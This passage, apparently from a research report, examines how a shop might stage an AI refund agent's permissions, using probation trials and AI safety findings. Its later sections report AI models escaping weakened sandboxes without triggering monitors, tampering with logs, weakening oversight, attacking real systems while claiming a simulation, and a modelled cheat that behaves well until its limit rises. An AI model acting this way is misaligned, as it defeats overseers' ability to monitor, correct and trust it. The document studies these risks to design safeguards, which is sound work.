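The shop could also start the new version with $4 instead of $1 in the betting test, so that it would need only 106 clean refunds to reach $20. But the chance of promoting an agent with a 2% error rate would rise from at most one in 20 to as much as one in five, so the shop would need a good reason to believe the new version resembles the old one.

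Research on training gives only limited support for that belief. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting temptations much like those in their tests, but its rate of misconduct fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included good reasons for resisting, the rate fell to about 3%. Training on a much smaller set of conversations, in which the AI advised people facing ethical dilemmas, worked equally well on the tests and better on a broader automated audit.

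A shop that judges new versions on stored cases can be misled if the supplier has trained on similar ones. Training directly on cases like the tests improved the test results without reducing misconduct in separate audits. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 that way, and the model's blackmail rate was close to zero, but in situations unlike its training it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. The shop should therefore keep its stored cases away from the supplier and add new ones for each version.

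Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's account of how Claude should behave) and on stories about admirable AIs. The resulting improvements in behaviour lasted through later reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. But in *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026), two models with identical final alignment training ended up with different values because they had earlier been trained on different documents. A supplier's assurance that it used "the same safety training" is therefore weak evidence that two versions will behave alike.

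Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, report more encouraging results. AI agents devised training methods against ten failures, including deception, and the best methods also worked on a separate benchmark, in longer audits and on models up to 4.7 times larger. This is evidence that a training method can work on another model, but not that a trained model will pass its good behaviour on to its successor. Overall, Lindsey judges that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

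Most of this research concerns serious misconduct in invented situations, so it provides little evidence about whether a new version will misread a returns policy. The shop could reasonably give the new version some credit for the old one's record on ordinary refunds if it does well on fresh cases. It should give none for actions such as emailing customer records, where a rare lapse could be disastrous and even the old version had little track record.

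The shop can avoid much of this guesswork by running the new version in parallel. Both versions receive every request, but only the old one can pay. A clerk then checks the refunds on which they disagree. Suppose the old version gets 5 refunds in 1,000 wrong, and the two versions disagree on 10. If the clerk finds that the old version was wrong on three of those and the new one on six, the new version makes about eight errors per 1,000:

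5 − 3 + 6 = 8

Errors common to both versions cancel out in the comparison, so an hour of checking is enough for a first estimate. Because the numbers are small, the shop should continue checking for several weeks. The old record is useful again as a baseline. Comparing the two versions seems the best choice for a model update whenever the supplier keeps the old one available.

Parallel running can't show how a version performs when its actions have consequences. Shajari makes the same point about trading with pretend money, which leaves out failed trades, partly filled orders and the effect of the agent's own orders on prices. At the shop, fraudsters won't look for weaknesses in a version that never pays them. The new version should therefore start with small refunds even if it does well in the parallel run.

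### Withdrawals and actions already approved

Withdrawing a permission prevents new approvals, but earlier approvals may still be waiting to take effect. Shajari's solution is to number each version of an agent's authority and attach the current number to every approval. In the paper's example, a trading order meets a reduced limit as follows:

1. The system approves the order under version 41 and places it in a queue.
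2. New evidence reduces the agent's trading limit, so the authority version becomes 42.
3. A program takes the order from the queue and tries to submit it. The enforcement point compares the two numbers and rejects the order.
4. If the policy allows another attempt, the order goes through the full approval process under version 42.

A system that checked permission only at the first step would have submitted the order. A system that cancelled approvals only when someone edited the policy would also have submitted it, because the policy stayed the same and the evidence changed.

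Suppose the shop pays its refunds at midnight. The agent approves a $400 refund at 4 pm, and the head of customer service demotes the agent to drafting at 5 pm. At midnight, the payment system finds the old version number and sends the refund to a clerk. A promotion also changes the number. Shajari's prototype uses one number for all of an agent's permissions, so a change to the agent's email permission would also force the shop to reapprove every waiting refund, although software could reapprove those still within the agent's limit.

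Shajari tested a simpler case than the one with the queue. The prototype approved an action under version 1, reduced the agent's authority, and then presented the old approval directly to a gateway in front of a simulated broker. The gateway rejected it, and the broker received nothing. Shajari designed the framework, the software and the tests, and has applied for patents on parts of the approach. The experiments covered only this trading system and didn't compare it with other ways of withdrawing permission.

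They also didn't involve an outside company such as a bank. If the shop checks the version number and then calls the bank, the agent's authority could change in between. Checking immediately before the call shortens that gap. To close it, the check and the payment must form a single step that can't be interrupted, or the bank must refuse outdated numbers. A new version number can't reverse a payment that the bank has irrevocably accepted. Version numbers also can't help before someone notices the problem, because the old number remains current until then.

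### Credentials, sub-agents and unfinished tasks

Short-lived credentials limit the harm if a withdrawal of the agent's permission never reaches the payment system. If the agent works around the clock, it could pay one or two more refunds before a 15-minute credential expires, compared with about 143 on a credential that lasts a day.

Expiry doesn't necessarily stop work that another system has already accepted. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, explain that an agent may have used its credential to obtain another one, or to start a job that never checks the credential again. Stopping the agent's program doesn't necessarily stop that work either, and a message confirming cancellation may mean only that another system has agreed to try to cancel it.

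Sub-agents, to which an agent hands part of its work, make withdrawal even harder. Suppose the refund agent and the finance department share a payments agent. If the shop shuts down the payments agent when it demotes the refund agent, it also stops the finance department's work. If the shop leaves it running, the payments agent may complete the refund agent's old requests using the finance department's permission.

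Zhu and Wang propose recording which grant of authority each task depends on. When the shop withdraws the refund agent's grant, each task that relies on it must end or get explicit approval under another grant that is sufficient on its own. The shop must also account for messages in transit, since the sender's outbox and the receiver's inbox can both look empty while a request is between them. If a system doesn't respond, the shop should treat the result as unknown rather than assume the work has stopped.

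Zhu and Wang tested their design without any outside services. A scheduled action still took effect in two runs that relied on cancellation alone, and in one that withdrew the authority but put no barrier where the action took effect. In two other runs, withdrawing the authority and adding the barrier blocked the action. These few cases demonstrate the mechanism, but not how reliably it would work across real companies' systems.

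Some tasks can cause harm if abandoned halfway. Suppose a customer paid for an order with $60 on a card and a $40 gift voucher. The agent cancels the order and refunds the card, but the shop withdraws the agent's permission before it can refund the voucher. If the agent stops there, the customer has neither the goods nor the $40. Zhu and Wang's method can establish that no further action will happen under the old permission, but it doesn't complete or reverse a task.

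The shop should decide how to handle such cases before the agent starts work. It can discard refunds that the agent has only proposed and cancel approved ones that haven't begun. For a task in progress, it could issue a permission that expires within the hour and covers only the remaining steps, such as restoring the customer's voucher. If the shop suspects that someone has taken control of the agent, a clerk should finish the task instead.

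## What probation shows about monitoring and sanctions

Courts have long let people keep their freedom only while they comply with conditions. *Probation in the U.S.* (Petersilia, 1997) quotes a definition of probation as supervision by a probation officer instead of imprisonment, for as long as the person meets certain standards. *Community Supervision & Public Safety* (Doleac and LaForest, 2022) reports that five out of six people convicted of a crime in the United States get probation rather than prison.

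The conditions may include regular meetings with the officer, drug tests, a curfew, fees and a job. Someone who misses a meeting has committed a *technical violation*, which Petersilia and Turner (1991) define as behaviour that the court's order forbids but the law does not. After one or more violations, a judge can *revoke* probation and send the person to prison. A judge can also grant *early discharge*, which ends supervision before the term is over. In 2019, 37% of people who left probation did so without completing it satisfactorily, for example because they went to prison or absconded.

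Evaluations of graduated driver licensing had to compare states or years, but researchers have randomly assigned people to different kinds of probation. These trials therefore give better evidence about the effects of monitoring and penalties, at least on people.

### Swift, certain and modest sanctions

Under ordinary probation, officers often let violations accumulate until a judge imposes months or years in prison. Hawken and Kleiman (2009), in *Managing Drug Involved Probationers with Swift and Certain Sanctions*, argue that this works badly because impulsive people respond more to mild punishment that is immediate and likely than to severe punishment that is remote. When violations are common, officers and courts also can't deal with them all, so each one is less likely to be punished, which encourages more.

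Judge Steven Alm started Hawaii's Opportunity Probation with Enforcement, or HOPE, in 2004. At a warning hearing, the judge tells probationers that every violation will have a consequence. They then call a hotline each weekday morning to find out whether they must take a drug test that day. At first, they take a test about six times a month. Anyone who fails goes before the judge, usually within 72 hours, and typically spends a few days in jail. To keep the workload manageable, officers report violations on a two-page form, and hearings average less than seven minutes.

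In the pilot, the share of positive drug tests fell from 53% to 9% within three months. That comparison is weak, because the pilot took people who violated often, some of whom would probably have improved anyway, and the comparison group started at only 22%. A randomised trial gave better evidence. Bulman, in *Hawaii HOPE*, reports the results after one year:

| | HOPE | Ordinary probation |
|---|---|---|
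| New arrest | 21% | 47% |
| Positive drug tests | 13% | 46% |
| Probation revoked | 7% | 15% |
| Days of incarceration imposed | 138 | 267 |

*HOPE II* (Hawken, Kulick and colleagues, 2016) found that HOPE participants were still less likely to return to prison, but the difference in new crimes had narrowed. *Evaluation of the Honest Opportunity Probation with Enforcement Demonstration Field Experiment* (Lattimore, Dawes and colleagues, 2018) cites the follow-up's finding that 42% of HOPE participants had a new charge, compared with 47% of people on ordinary probation. That difference could easily be due to chance.

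South Dakota applied the same idea to alcohol. Its 24/7 Sobriety programme began in 2005 with people rearrested for drink-driving. They had to take a breath test every morning and evening to stay out of jail before trial. Anyone who failed or skipped a test went to jail at once, usually for a day or two. The tests had to be frequent because alcohol leaves the body quickly. A 160-pound man who has five drinks in two hours will probably register zero about eight hours later.

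Counties joined the programme at different times, so *Efficacy of Frequent Monitoring With Swift, Certain, and Modest Sanctions for Violations* (Kilmer, Nicosia and colleagues, 2013) compared changes in arrests from 2001 to 2010 in counties that had adopted it with changes elsewhere. Repeat drink-driving arrests fell by 12% (95% confidence interval 2% to 21%), and domestic violence arrests fell by 9%. Traffic crashes did not clearly fall overall. Participants passed 99.3% of about 3.7 million breath tests.

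RAND's *Frequent Alcohol Testing Lowers the Likelihood Offenders Will Be Rearrested* (2020) describes a later study of 16,513 people arrested for a second or third drink-driving offence. Over the following year, those who took part in the programme were almost 50% less likely to have a new arrest or lose their probation. This is compatible with the much smaller county figure because county arrests include those of people who never joined. Neither study assigned people at random, so judges may have chosen people who would have done better anyway, although the staggered start across counties makes that less of a concern.

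### The trials that found no benefit

HOPE spread quickly, and by January 2015, 28 states had similar programmes. The US Department of Justice paid for a larger test in Arkansas, Massachusetts, Oregon and Texas, where researchers randomly assigned 1,504 people to HOPE or to their county's ordinary probation. The first results, in *Outcome Findings From the HOPE Demonstration Field Experiment* (2016), showed no significant reduction in arrests except in drug-related arrests at one site.

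In the final report, Lattimore and colleagues found that 40% of the HOPE group had a new arrest, compared with 44% of the group on ordinary probation. Judges revoked probation for 25% of the HOPE group and 22% of the ordinary probation group, while 28% of the HOPE group had a new conviction, compared with 26%. CrimeSolutions, the Department of Justice's database of programme evaluations, lists more new convictions per person for the HOPE group (0.50 against 0.3). HOPE also cost more, about $14,700 per person over two years compared with $11,400, mainly because of treatment and time in custody.

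Delaware's Decide Your Time programme resembles the refund agent's levels more closely than HOPE does, because it reduced supervision for good conduct and increased it for bad. Participants started with random weekly urine tests and moved to monthly reporting after three clean months. A failed test or missed appointment led to four days in a violation centre, followed by tests twice a week and Saturday treatment sessions. Another failure added a 6 pm curfew. Participants returned to weekly tests after 30 days of compliance.

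O'Connell, Brent and Visher (2016), in *Decide Your Time*, randomly assigned 400 high-risk drug users to this programme or to standard probation. CrimeSolutions reports no significant difference between the groups in arrests, drug use or successful completion after 18 months. Doleac and LaForest read the trial more favourably, citing a reanalysis by Doleac and others that found suggestive evidence of fewer arrests and less incarceration. Even on that reading, any effects were smaller than Hawaii's first-year result.

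### Why the results differed

The four sites followed the design closely, so poor implementation seems unlikely to explain the results, although Hawken and Kleiman had warned in 2009 that a less skilful copy might not work. Lattimore and colleagues set 11 standards, such as whether every violation led to a sanction, and each site met at least nine of them at least 60% of the time. The main failure was speed. Only one site held hearings within three days at least 60% of the time, though more than three-quarters of violators had a hearing within a week. Hawken led the team that trained the sites. In Delaware, an on-site evaluator continuously reviewed officers' records to keep the programme on track.

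Alm argues that the sites copied the wrong part of HOPE. He told the evaluators that its sanctions were meant to support skilled counselling matched to each person's risks and needs. Hawaii's probation officers all had master's degrees in social work and training in behavioural therapy. Lattimore and colleagues reply that they didn't measure this component because the government's call for proposals didn't describe it. They add that at least two of the sites already based ordinary probation partly on the same principles. The trial is therefore strong evidence against adding swift sanctions alone, but much weaker evidence about combining them with the counselling Alm described.

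Ordinary probation may also have been better at the new sites. At two of them, judges revoked probation for only 9% and 13% of the comparison group, so HOPE had little room to reduce revocations. At one, officers could already order short jail stays. This would explain why revocations didn't fall, but not why arrests barely did, since 44% of the comparison group had a new arrest and there was room for that figure to drop. Some critics had doubted HOPE from the start. Cullen and colleagues, quoted by Lattimore and colleagues, call it "zero-tolerance supervision" and think deterrence was never likely to achieve much.

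South Dakota's results may be better because its test was more closely tied to the harm: someone who is sober can't drive drunk, but passing a drug test doesn't rule out burglary. That would favour penalties for the harm itself, such as wrong refunds, over penalties for breaking rules that only sometimes matter. This is a guess, because the programmes also had different participants and researchers evaluated them differently.

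### Closer and lighter supervision

Courts can also supervise people more closely. *Evaluating Intensive Supervision Probation/Parole* (Petersilia and Turner, 1993) covered 14 programmes in nine states, with about 2,000 offenders. (Parole is supervision after early release from prison.) People under intensive supervision met their officers an average of 5.8 times a month, compared with 1.6 for the comparison group. Within a year, 37% of those under intensive supervision had a new arrest, compared with 33% of the comparison group, and 65% had a technical violation, compared with 38%. In Houston, 21% of those under intensive supervision went back to prison for technical violations, compared with 4% of those under routine supervision.

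A Philadelphia trial of 832 higher-risk probationers gave much the same result. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Impact of Intensive Supervision* (2017) reports no difference in offending after 12 months, but more absconding, technical violations and incarceration among those under closer supervision.

Barnes and colleagues tested the opposite change in Philadelphia in 2007 and 2008. They used a forecasting model to identify 1,559 people unlikely to commit serious crimes, and randomly assigned some of them to fewer meetings. Those people saw an officer about 2.4 times a year instead of 4.5. CrimeSolutions' *Philadelphia Low-Intensity Community Supervision Experiment* reports no significant difference in reoffending, time to rearrest or reincarceration. The officers' time was better spent elsewhere, but the result applies only to people the model had judged low-risk, and the reduction was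 only about two meetings a year.

Early discharge goes further by ending supervision altogether. The best evidence on whether this is safe, and on whether the prospect of it improves conduct, comes from parole. On safety, Doleac and LaForest cite a study in Georgia in which extra time under parole supervision had no effect on returns to prison. On incentives, they cite another Georgia study, in which prisoners who lost the chance of early release broke more prison rules and returned to prison more often after release. HOPE later added early termination as a reward for compliance, but it softened its sanctions at the same time, so its results can't show what the reward achieved.

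This is a reason for the shop to check the refund agent less on tasks it has done well, but not to stop checking. The police will probably notice if a probationer reoffends after discharge, but if the shop stops checking refunds, nobody else will look for the wrong ones.

### More checks find more breaches

Petersilia and Turner warned that recorded reoffending depends on enforcement as well as conduct. Someone under close supervision may commit no more crimes than someone under routine supervision and still be arrested more often. The four-site HOPE trial shows how misleading violation counts can be.

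| | HOPE | Ordinary probation |
|---|---|---|
| People | 743 | 761 |
| Drug tests | 26,991 | 4,942 |
| Drug-related violations | 2,107 | 915 |
| Violations per 1,000 tests | 78 | 185 |

The HOPE group had more than twice as many drug violations but fewer than half as many per test. Both figures can mislead, because the HOPE group was tested much more often and officers on ordinary probation may have tested mainly people they suspected. To get a fair comparison, the researchers collected mouth swabs from both groups at follow-up interviews, and fewer of the HOPE group tested positive. This is the best sign that HOPE reduced drug use, although no more than 36% of participants completed either interview, and those in custody gave no swab.

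The shop could make the same mistake with two agents. Suppose it checks 500 refunds a week from an agent with a 1% error rate and 100 from an agent with a 2% error rate. The reviewer will find about five errors by the better agent and two by the worse one. If the shop demotes agents after a fixed number of errors, it will penalize whichever one it checks more. It should instead compare error rates from a random sample, kept separate from checks prompted by suspicion.

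Closer checking after a demotion can also keep an agent stuck at the lower level. Suppose the shop restores a permission after one week in which nobody finds an error. An agent with a 0.5% error rate would pass in 61% of weeks if the reviewer checked 100 refunds, but in fewer than 1% of weeks if clerks checked all 1,000. The betting test described earlier avoids this problem because correct refunds count in the agent's favour.

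Adding rules has the same effect as adding checks. Each new condition is another thing to break, and the breach may have little to do with anything that matters. Petersilia and Turner found that people with technical violations in the California and Texas programmes were no more likely than others to be arrested for a new crime. The shop might require its agent to enter a reason code for every refund. Before demoting the agent for missing codes, the shop should find out whether refunds without codes are wrong more often than the rest. If they aren't, it can fix the form and leave the agent's limit alone.

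### What carries over to an AI agent

A night in jail may frighten a person (*deterrence*), reveal that they can't stop using drugs (*information*), keep them off the street (*incapacitation*), or lead to treatment (*rehabilitation*), and it can do several of these at once. Demoting an AI agent may have only some of these effects.

Deterrence is the least likely to carry over to the agent itself, because an agent with a fixed model and no memory between cases keeps no record of having been demoted. Even people who can fear jail may not respond much to the threat of it. Most of the HOPE participants who gave in-depth interviews at the four sites said they hadn't given possible punishment much thought. A threat could still work without fear if the agent acts differently when its instructions mention a penalty, and the shop can test that by running stored cases with and without the warning.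 But an agent that acts to keep its permission might hide its mistakes, so the shop would have to check for that as well.

Deterrence makes more sense for the company that supplies the agent, which has money to lose. But demoting the agent mostly penalises the shop, which has to pay clerks to approve every refund. A contract could shift some of the cost to the supplier. If the reviewer checks a random 10% of refunds and the average wrong refund costs $50, the supplier could credit the shop $500 for each error found, which would cover the shop's losses from wrong refunds on average. Hawaii's experience suggests applying these credits every week instead of threatening to cancel the contract, a threat the shop would seldom carry out.

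Probation is an imperfect model for penalizing companies because they have more control over the evidence than probationers do. A probationer can't decide how often the court tests for drugs or what counts as a positive result, but a supplier can dispute every error or negotiate a narrower definition of an error, and the shop's own managers can weaken the checks. Penalties for companies therefore need the same independent sampling and review as the agent's track record.

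HOPE's method of using violations to decide who needed treatment, instead of assessing everyone at the start, carries over well to AI agents. In the pilot, 48% of participants violated at least once, 32% at least twice and 22% at least three times, and the court ordered treatment for about 15%. The shop can do something similar by sending only the failing kind of refund back to clerks and watching whether the errors continue in the agent's drafts. An error that appears once may need no repair, but if errors keep appearing in returns of damaged goods, the engineers can look for the cause there.

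The most serious objection is that behavior under supervision may not predict behavior without it. Some people in the four-site trial told interviewers that they were complying only until probation ended and then planned to return to drugs and crime. An agent's track record would have the same weakness if the agent could tell which of its actions someone would check.

Incapacitation carries over to AI agents almost completely, since it doesn't depend on the agent's goals or understanding. *In This Issue*, an introduction to a set of journal articles on alcohol, describes how Voas and Fisher list incapacitation alongside punishment and treatment as court sanctions for drunk drivers. Incapacitating sanctions include suspending a licence and fitting an ignition interlock, which stops the car from starting if the driver has been drinking. A suspended driver can still drive illegally, but an interlock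 blocks the act itself. The shop's payment system works like an interlock when it blocks a $400 refund attempted by a demoted agent.

An interlock covers only one car, though, and the driver can borrow another. If the shop blocks refunds but the agent can still issue store credit, a fraudster who fools the agent will ask for credit instead. The shop should list every way the agent can give away money and apply the demotion to all of them.

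Rehabilitating an agent is mostly up to its developer or operator, who can change its instructions, tools or training. In principle, this should be easier than rehabilitating a person, because a developer can test a repair on hundreds of cases in an afternoon and apply it to every copy of the agent. With people, even substantial help may not be enough. In the four-site trial, 33% of the HOPE group went to residential treatment, compared with 11% on ordinary probation, but arrests were about the same in both groups. Doleac and LaForest see more promise in cognitive behavioural therapy, which reduced arrests in several randomised trials but not all.

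The main objection is that a repair may fix only the cases the developer tested. For example, a new instruction about late returns could make the agent too strict with customers whose parcels the courier delayed.

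## Good behaviour by an agent that knows it is watched

Suppose the refund agent had an aim the shop would never accept, such as sending money to a group of fraudsters. It would do best to pay every refund correctly while the shop was deciding how far to trust it, and to start cheating only once it had a high refund limit and few checks. Until then, its track record would look like an honest agent's. This *strategic compliance* is a danger only if the agent has such an aim, can tell when its permission depends on its conduct, behaves better because of that, and gains more by waiting than by cheating immediately.

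A clean record is much better evidence of competence than of honesty. Suppose one agent in 100 is a cheat of this kind, and the shop's agent gets 1,000 checked refunds right in a row. A careless agent with a 2% error rate would have less than a one in 500 million chance of doing that. But a patient cheat would do it as easily as an honest agent, so the chance that the shop's agent is a cheat is still one in 100. If half of all cheats were impatient enough to cheat during those 1,000 refunds, the chance would fall to about one in 200.

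### When a cheat would wait

Joel Sobel's economics paper *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) models this problem between people. A decision-maker relies on an adviser who may be a friend, with the same interests, or an enemy, with opposite ones. The enemy gives honest advice for a while to earn trust, then lies when the stakes are high enough. The decision-maker stops listening only after the harm is done.

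Joel Watson reached a more hopeful result in *Starting Small and Renegotiation* (1999) and *Starting Small and Commitment* (2002). In his models, neither partner knows whether the other would gain from betrayal. If they start with low stakes and raise them slowly, untrustworthy partners betray early, when they can do little harm. Those who remain are increasingly likely to be trustworthy.

Which result applies to the refund agent depends on how patient a cheat would be. Suppose it can steal once, up to its current limit, and then loses its permission for good. It gains nothing from honest work. Its limit is $50 for ten weeks and $500 after that. If *d* is the value it puts today on getting a dollar next week, it waits when:

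500 × *d*¹⁰ > 50

This is true when *d* is above about 0.79.

| Value today of a dollar next week | Value today of stealing $500 in ten weeks | What the cheat does | Weeks at $50 that would make it steal early |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.70 | $14 | Steals $50 at once | 7 |
| $0.90 | $174 | Waits for the $500 limit | 22 |
| $0.99 | $452 | Waits for the $500 limit | 230 |

The shop could expose the second cheat by waiting 22 weeks before raising the limit. Or it could raise the limit by up to 11% a week, which is too slow to reward this cheat for waiting. The limit would still take 22 weeks to reach $500, but the agent would do more of the work in the meantime. The third cheat would outwait almost any shop, unless it expected its supplier to replace it within a few months and didn't care what its successor did.

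An agent with a fixed model and no memory between cases can't track how many weeks have passed, but it can build a misleading record without planning to. If it tends to handle small refunds honestly and cheat on large ones, its record on small refunds will look the same as that of an agent that deliberately behaves well for as long as it takes to be trusted with large ones. Starting the agent on small refunds can't expose that tendency. Having it draft large refunds for a clerk might, unless it also behaves differently when a clerk has the final say.

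### Recognising a test

There is strong evidence that models can suspect they are being tested, which researchers call *evaluation awareness*. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release, and in 96% of runs the model considered whether it was being evaluated. The figure appears in 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). An earlier model, Mythos Preview, privately considered the possibility in about 29% of transcripts, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. The two figures come from different tests, so they don't measure a trend.

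A model that suspects a test in nearly every test run may still be unable to tell tests from real work. If Mythos 5.2 also suspected a test in 90% of real jobs, its suspicion would be a poor guide to whether it was being tested, and a model that behaved well whenever it suspected a test would behave well almost all the time. To find out whether a model can tell the difference, researchers also need to measure how often it suspects a test in real use.

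*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes an Anthropic measure that comes closer to measuring conduct. An investigator with tools for reading a model's internal activity reviews each audit transcript, and a judge then scores whether the model treated the situation as a test and let that shape a substantive choice. The judge found this in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. But cheema objects that Anthropic hardly estimates how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

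### How suspicion affects conduct

Anthropic also tests whether models respect a *sandbox*, an isolated environment that limits what an agent can reach. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that, in a deliberately weakened sandbox, Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside it in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5. Mythos 5.2 was also more likely than other recent Claude models to say it suspected it was being tested, which Anthropic says makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict.

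Either better training or better recognition of tests could explain the fall from 39% to about 3%. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about which explains why models newer than Mythos 5 behaved better. The amount of improvement also depends on what counts as misconduct. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes an Anthropic test that gives models routine tasks in weakened sandboxes, with something useful just outside. Recent Claude models still reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases, but they then misbehaved far less often than earlier models.

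More direct evidence comes from changing only what a model is told about who is watching. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning once they knew a monitor was present, 凤凰网 reports. In an assessment of cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 was more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answers. Both results show that observation affects what models write, but not that it affects whether they follow rules. Models can also deliberately underperform on tests when prompted to. An AISI report, summarised in CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), found no evidence that they did so spontaneously.

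A model can also behave worse because it suspects a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines the AISI cybersecurity challenge mentioned earlier, in which AISI had deliberately left internet access on. In nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5's unsanctioned actions affected real people and organisations. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the exercise in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) and found that the model often gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were simulated. It frequently attacked even in situations where it acknowledged, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

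Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating misconduct in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Good conduct deserves less weight when the model has recognised the test, because it may have behaved well only for the test. So the shop has good reason to demote its agent after a failed test, but less reason to promote it after a passed one.

### Mistakes and hidden aims

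Most of the serious failures researchers have examined look like bad judgment in pursuit of an assigned task. Anthropic studied four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during security exercises that were supposed to be offline. It blamed recklessness and biased reasoning, in which models misread evidence in ways that justified carrying on. It found no evidence that the models had goals beyond the task or tried to evade oversight, and it found no other cases as severe in a scan of about 481 million transcripts. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that Anthropic was "fairly confident" that earlier misconduct by Mythos Preview reflected attempts to solve the user's task rather than a hidden goal.

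This is encouraging for a grantor who measures conduct, because a reckless agent has no reason to hold back until it is promoted. But some recklessness appears only when an agent can't finish its task within the rules. In one of Anthropic's recreations, the task could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope, and Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Newer models did so about 30% of the time. A thousand straightforward refunds won't show what the refund agent does when the payment system rejects a refund and the customer keeps demanding it. The shop has to create some of these cases and see whether the agent hands them to a clerk or looks for another way to pay the customer.

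The absence of proven scheming is weaker evidence than it seems, because an agent that successfully hid its aims would leave no incident to investigate. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI reported that its agents had tried to tamper with their own logs and weaken monitoring of internal work, although their written reasoning about it remained transparent.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) says that a model is very unlikely to have undetected severe misalignment throughout its behaviour. For misalignment that appears only in some contexts, the report claims only that the expected harm is low, and acknowledges that some forms may be harder to find and more harmful than expected. Context-dependent misalignment matters more for promotion, because promotion changes the agent's context. After the security incidents, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk that misalignment will cause catastrophic harm from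 very low to low.

### Checks on live work

The Institute for Security and Technology argues that control should depend less on testing before release and more on staged deployment, live monitoring and repeated authorisation. Live checks remove one difference between test and practice, since a real refund contains no clues that it is a test. If the payment system waits until the agent has acted and then randomly chooses which refunds someone will check, the agent can't behave well only on those refunds.

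The agent may still know its level, and therefore how likely a check is. The shop can hide some of this by having the agent submit every refund the same way and letting the payment system decide whether a clerk must approve it. But the shop can't hide the size of a refund, so a dishonest agent could still behave well only on the small ones.

Live checks also depend on someone noticing the misconduct. AISI put models in simulated sandboxes with a monitor that saw their actions but not their reasoning. 凤凰网 reports that in the least protected sandbox, 45% of the attempts Mythos 5.2 carried out got past the boundary without triggering an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. Those figures exclude the 64% of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused, and it was tested with its safeguards off. They are therefore little guide to how often it would try to get past the boundary, but they are a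 reason not to treat the absence of an alarm as proof of good conduct.

A permanent chance of inspection is better than a probation that ends, because an agent that knows its checks will stop after six months can wait until then to misbehave. Some people in the HOPE trial planned to return to drugs when their supervision stopped. Suppose a cheating agent steals $500 at a time, the shop checks a random 10% of refunds, and the first theft anyone recognises ends the agent's permission. The agent will commit ten thefts on average, including the one that exposes it, for a loss of $5,000. If the reviewer misses 40% of thefts, the average rises to about 17 thefts and $8,300.

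Inspection therefore limits the damage even if it doesn't deter the agent. To deter it, the shop would have to make the permission worth more than the thefts, which is difficult with an agent that wants the permission only to steal. The shop's demotion rule requires two wrong refunds in one week's sample, so an agent that stole once a week and issued no other wrong refunds would never trigger it. Any refund that looks deliberate, such as one with no matching order, should suspend the permission by itself.

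None of this helps with an action that does all its harm at once, such as emailing the whole customer database to a stranger. The shop should therefore keep a limit on that action even for an agent with a perfect record.

### Evidence from inside the model

If good conduct can't distinguish an honest agent from a patient cheat, a grantor could look for evidence of how the agent reached its decisions. The easiest source is the reasoning that many models write before they act, but models can increasingly solve problems without writing it. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes without any written working, while the previous best was about six minutes. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor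 AI systems are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

Written reasoning can also mislead its readers. Anthropic first described its incidents as closer to operational failures, partly because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. It later decided it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said. New monitors that read models' reasoning missed the Mythos 5 incident when Anthropic tested them, because they accepted the model's reasoning that the harm wasn't real.

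*Interpretability* research tries to work out what a model is computing from its internal activity rather than from its own account. In principle, it could show that an agent was honest only because it expected a check, which no number of correct refunds could reveal. The results are still tentative, though. For the Mythos 5 incident, Anthropic's analysis only "weakly suggested" that the model's statements were sometimes inconsistent with, or more confident than, its internal state. If a search finds no hidden aim, the tools may have missed one.

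The shop probably can't examine a supplier's model, so it would have to rely on the supplier, which benefits if no problems are found. Outside investigators can reduce this conflict of interest. Anthropic gave METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, wide access to its transcripts and staff for an independent investigation of the incidents, initially for eight weeks. Few buyers of a refund agent could demand that much access, but a large customer or a certifier might be able to.

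A simpler method is to rerun the agent from the same point with one fact changed. Anthropic did this with transcripts from the incidents. Mythos 5's conduct barely changed as Anthropic made it clearer that the systems were real, until the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 went ahead with its attack much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

The shop could run the agent twice on 300 stored refund requests, once with a note that an auditor will read the decision and once with a note that nobody will. If no decision changes, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1% on how often the note would change a decision in similar cases. The bound means little if the agent recognises both versions as tests. A changed decision would be much more informative, and the shop should not raise the agent's limit until someone can explain the change.

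## Staged permission in Utah prescriptions and California driverless cars

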